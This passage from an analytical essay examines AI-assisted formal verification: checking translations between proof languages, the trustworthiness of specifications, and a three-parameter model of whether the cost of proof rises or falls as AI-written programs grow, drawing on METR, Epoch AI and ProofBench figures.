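The generator reads a statement in Rocq and produces the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. The AI writes the Lean version, and another tool converts it back into Rocq so that both versions are in the same language. The AI must then prove that they are equivalent. "Equivalent" had to be defined carefully, because if any two true statements counted as equivalent, "true" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". The generator therefore requires the parts of the two statements to correspond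 as well.

The same approach could work for other tasks where a new program must do the same as an old one, such as speeding up existing code. Theorem Labs also expects many new features to be largely rearrangements of existing ones. But if a feature does something new, a person still has to decide what it should do. The generator also carries over any mistakes in the original statements it translates.

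Shared libraries of definitions save reading in a similar way. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how researchers who formalised the prime number theorem added reusable definitions and lemmas to Lean's library. If experts checked the 10,000 lines behind the Hodge conjecture and added them to Mathlib, later theorems about the same objects could be stated briefly.

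SP1 Hypercube provides some evidence that shared specifications are more reliable. Its theorems relied on the official RISC-V model, which many other projects also use. The mistakes Gunton described were in the assumptions and definitions written specifically for SP1. But sharing does not guarantee correctness. Every Lean program used the same faulty runtime function until a fuzzer found the bug. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one wrong statement in Mathlib could undermine every result that builds on it.

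### What "verified" leaves out

Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved. He recalls that when researchers called CompCert or seL4 verified, others assumed the theorems weren't trivial. Verification took so much work that researchers staked their reputations on it. Other experts reviewed the results and built on them, but both systems still had bugs.

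AI has removed much of that protection by making proofs easy to produce. Keles guesses that it has increased the amount of software tenfold and the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. The number of people able to judge a specification has surely not grown nearly as fast, so the average specification probably gets less expert attention than before. Keles thinks every announcement should state what the theorems prove, what they leave out and what readers have to trust. He credits the announcements about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries with doing this.

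He also doubts that reviewers could ever approve a complete specification for some kinds of software. He compares a database to a car's engine, whose job engineers can describe exactly, and a user interface to the seat, which depends on guidelines, taste and customer requests. People can still prove particular properties of an interface, for example that a "delete" button always asks for confirmation. But no formula defines a good interface, so reviewers could not tell from reading a specification whether it covers everything users want.

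## Which grows faster: the ability to write proofs or the size of what must be proved

If the specification stays the same and nobody has to read anything new, most of the remaining work is searching for proofs. More capable AI systems write larger programs, which need more proof, but they also write each piece of proof with less effort. Whether the total effort rises or falls depends on how fast programs grow, how much extra proof a larger program needs, and how fast the effort per piece of proof falls.

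### A model with three numbers

Suppose the programs that AI proposes double in size every d months, and the price of a unit of proof halves every h months. The number of units a program needs grows as its size to the power a, so doubling the program's size doubles that number if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2.

In d months the size doubles once, so the work grows by a factor of 2ᵃ, which is the same as a doublings. In the same d months the price halves d/h times. The total falls if there are more halvings than doublings. In symbols, if the first proof costs C₀, the cost after t months is

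C₀ × 2^(at/d) × 2^(−t/h) = C₀ × 2^((a/d − 1/h)t).

This falls over time only if a/d is less than 1/h, or

a < d/h.

For d, the nearest published figure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person needs, and they count a task as one a model can complete if the model succeeds half the time. For h, Theorem has reported that the speed of AI verification doubles about every two months.

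With these numbers the threshold is 3.6/2 = 1.8. Take a 1,000-line program whose proof costs $10,000. After 18 months the program has doubled in size five times, to 32,000 lines, and the price of a unit of proof has halved nine times, to 1/512 of the original. If the work grows in proportion to size, the new proof costs $10,000 × 32/512, or $625. If it grows with the square of size, as Matichuk found for seL4's lemmas, the new proof costs $10,000 × 1,024/512, or $20,000.

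If the work grows exponentially with size, as it does in model checking with state explosion, there is no threshold. The work grows faster than any power of the size, so a price that halves at a steady rate eventually fails to offset the growth.

The model covers one proof at a time. If the number of programs needing proofs also doubled every year, the threshold for the total cost of verification would be 1.5.

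A company might care less about the total cost of proof than about how it compares with its other costs. If the same AI writes both the program and the proof, cheaper AI reduces both costs equally, so h doesn't affect their ratio. If the cost of writing a program is proportional to its size, the ratio of proof cost to writing cost grows as size to the power a − 1. The ratio stays constant under linear growth, but under quadratic growth it doubles whenever the program doubles in size. In the quadratic case, a proof that cost ten times as much as the program at the start would cost 320 times as much after 18 months. The total probably matters more for a power station's controller, since somebody will pay it if they can, while the ratio matters more for ordinary software that competes with unverified products.

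### What the two trends measure

Theorem's figure is for speed, but the model's input is a price. If ten AI agents finish in half the time that five would take, the speed has doubled but the bill is the same. Two months is therefore the right value for h only if the gain in speed came without extra spending. Theorem Labs's translation of a Rocq textbook doesn't confirm the trend either, because the saving was measured on one task at one point in time.

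The unit of proof also matters, and the useful price is the cost of proving a fixed statement. The figures in Udinmwen (2026), *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, work out at about 100,000 lines of Lean per page of the original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If a new model wrote proofs twice as long at half the price per line, proving the theorem would cost as much as before.

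METR's figure is only a proxy for program size. A day's work might produce a thousand lines of code or a one-line fix for an obscure bug. If longer tasks contain more planning and debugging, program size might grow only with the square root of task length. Size would then double every 7.2 months and the threshold would be 3.6, so verification would become cheaper even with cubic growth.

Task length is also a poor guide to how large a proof AI can complete. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers are checkable. Yet Anthropic's agents finished the Fermat proof, which mathematicians had expected to take years. A proof assistant checks the agents' work at every step, and the work divides into thousands of separate lemmas.

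In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to any claim about how fast AI capability grows. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has a unit like that. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks might be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 16 hours to 32. The question of whether verification costs grow faster than capability therefore has no answer until somebody chooses a unit. The model avoids this problem by using program size, which people can count.

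Both trends are short. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original trend took people eight hours or less. By comparison, the seL4 proof took 20 person-years. If the price of proof halved every two months for five years, it would fall by a factor of about a billion, and some limit, such as the cost of electricity, would almost certainly stop the fall before then.

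### How easily the answer changes

If task length doubles every 3.6 months and proof size grows with the square of task length, the total cost of proof stays constant when the price per unit of proof halves every 1.8 months. If the price takes about six days longer to halve, or two months in all, the total cost rises. A small change in the doubling time of task length can also change the outcome. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot. At that rate, the total cost would stay constant with the price halving every two months.

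Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time has fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At 210 days, or 6.9 months, the threshold would be about 3.5. Faster progress in what AI can build therefore makes verification less feasible unless proof-writing also speeds up. It may well do so, since better models usually improve both. The threshold would stay the same if both trends sped up or slowed down by the same factor.

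Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper disagree even more. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold per year, halving every 3.24 months. The study compares the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score at different dates on each of five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games such as chess (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

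In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted 21,024 posted prices for model quality and found that they roughly halved every 11.4 months. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used so many more tokens that this outweighed the drop in price per token. The estimated rate of decline is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions might have been in the models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly rate of decline moved by two-thirds of the original estimate.

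| Size doubles every | Price halves every | Threshold for a | Cost if a = 1 | Cost if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 months | 1.8 | Halves every 4.5 months | Doubles every 18 months |
| 6.9 months | 2 months | 3.5 | Halves every 2.8 months | Halves every 4.8 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.24 months | 1.1 | Halves every 2.7 years | Doubles every 4 months |
| 3.6 months | 11.4 months | 0.3 | Doubles every 5.3 months | Doubles every 2.1 months |
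| 3.6 months | Never | 0 | Doubles every 3.6 months | Doubles every 1.8 months |

Roodman's measure is probably the closest of these to what a verifier needs, because the owner of a program wants a proof that the checker accepts and can buy it from the cheapest model able to write one. Zhu's result is a reason for caution about proofs at the limit of what AI can do, which only the newest models can write and which may take them many tokens. But neither study measured the price of proofs about software.

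### What a proof costs on ProofBench

Vals AI's *ProofBench* measures the cost of proofs, though they are proofs of textbook mathematics. Its 100 problems come from advanced undergraduate and graduate courses. A model receives each problem in English and its statement in Lean, and has up to 40 turns to search Mathlib, test code and submit a proof. By the end of October 2026, four systems had proved all 100, at average costs ranging from $0.56 per problem for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to $9.35 for AlephProver, a specialised system.

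The price has fallen quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved 83 of the problems at $1.44 per attempt, or $1.73 per success. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 99 for 23 cents each, using about a quarter as many tokens. The price therefore halved nearly three times. People were using GPT-5.6 Sol by July, so this may have taken only about four months, which would make h less than a month and a half.

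The cost per success fell less between other pairs of models, about threefold from Claude Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 and about twofold from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Epoch AI notes that Vals AI chose a single reasoning setting for each model, so the settings may explain part of a difference in price.

These prices are some evidence about h but almost none about a, because the problems are all fairly small and independent, so a hundred of them cost a hundred times as much as one. In a kernel like seL4, the proofs do depend on each other, because each new operation has to preserve every existing invariant. Vals AI also had experts write and check every statement, so a model never has to work out what to prove.

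A benchmark that several systems have solved completely also can't show how much harder a problem a newer model could have solved, though it can still show that the model is cheaper. A system that can barely complete these proofs and one that could verify an operating system would both score 100%.

One algebraic geometry problem, taken from Robin Hartshorne's textbook, gives some idea of what harder proofs cost. AlephProver failed on it four times with a budget of $75, then succeeded with a higher limit at a cost of $113. The other 99 problems cost about $8 on average. Aristotle, another specialised system, first had to develop about 450 lines of supporting theory about dimension. Proving a large program correct is likely to require many such supporting results, because nobody has proved anything about its particular data structures.

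### How much extra proof a larger program needs

The exponent a is the least certain of the three numbers. Estimating it by comparing two verified programs is unreliable. The figures for seL4 and CompCert would give a value of nearly 5, presumably because the two programs have very different structures. Comparing the Signal proofs with Claude's proof about a program of 18,000 instructions gives about 1.2, but the Signal proofs establish much stronger properties and use a different proof assistant and kind of processor.

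The size of a program depends on where it runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes proofs about programs for x86, the kind of processor in most servers and many laptops. Anthropic's proofs were about RISC-V programs that used a simple standard library called musl. Most x86 programs use a more elaborate library, glibc, which runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before the program's own code starts. Its function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the version Leip's team had to verify, against 14 in musl. The glibc function therefore takes about 23 times as much proof if the work grows linearly with the number of instructions, and about 510 times as much if it grows quadratically.

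Leip, whose company sells security services, writes that proofs grow with the size and complexity of the code, but that the checker and the model of the processor only have to be built once. A proof about glibc's startup code might also be reused for many programs, though this first one assumes a particular processor. Reuse reduces the work needed for each new proof, but it changes the rate of growth only if the reused share keeps rising. If nine-tenths of every program is already verified, the remaining tenth still doubles when the program doubles in size.

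### Costs that fall more slowly

Human work may not get cheaper as fast as proofs do. Suppose that reviewing the specification of the 1,000-line program costs $2,000, which brings the total to $12,000. After 18 months of linear growth, the proof costs $625, down from $10,000. If the specification has grown with the program and reviewers are no faster, the review costs $64,000 and the total has risen more than fivefold. If the specification is only that the program must not crash, the review still costs $2,000 and the total falls to $2,625.

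AI may help with the review, but it has improved most at tasks whose answers a machine can check. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that this might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's update included some tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a specification leaves out something important is probably closer to these tasks than to writing a proof, which is consistent with Tolmach and Klaus's observation that the bottleneck has moved to specification.

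### Measurements that would decide it

To measure a, researchers would need to have one AI system prove the same property of many programs of different sizes and record how much work each proof took. Anthropic's no-crash proofs come close to this, since they apply one property to 239 entry points. Estimating a from them would require the number of instructions each entry point can reach and the number of tokens Claude used on it, for both successful and failed attempts. If the failures were left out, the largest programs in the sample would tend to be unusually easy for their size, and the estimate of a would be too low.

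The costs wouldn't have to be very precise if the range of sizes were wide. When one program is ten times as large as another, an error of a factor of two in their relative cost changes the estimate of the exponent a by 0.3. When it is a hundred times as large, the same error changes the estimate by only 0.15, which is small enough to tell linear growth from quadratic.

To measure h, researchers could have each new generation of models verify the same large programs and compare the costs. They would have to keep the finished proofs out of the training data, or a later model might just reproduce them. The programs should also be hard enough that current models fail on some, so that the test isn't saturated within a few months as ProofBench was.

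Measuring d requires recording the size of what people ask AI to build and want verified, counting only code that nobody has verified before. Companies that use AI to write software already have most of this information. They could also record the hours people spend writing and approving specifications, which nobody can work out later from the published proofs.
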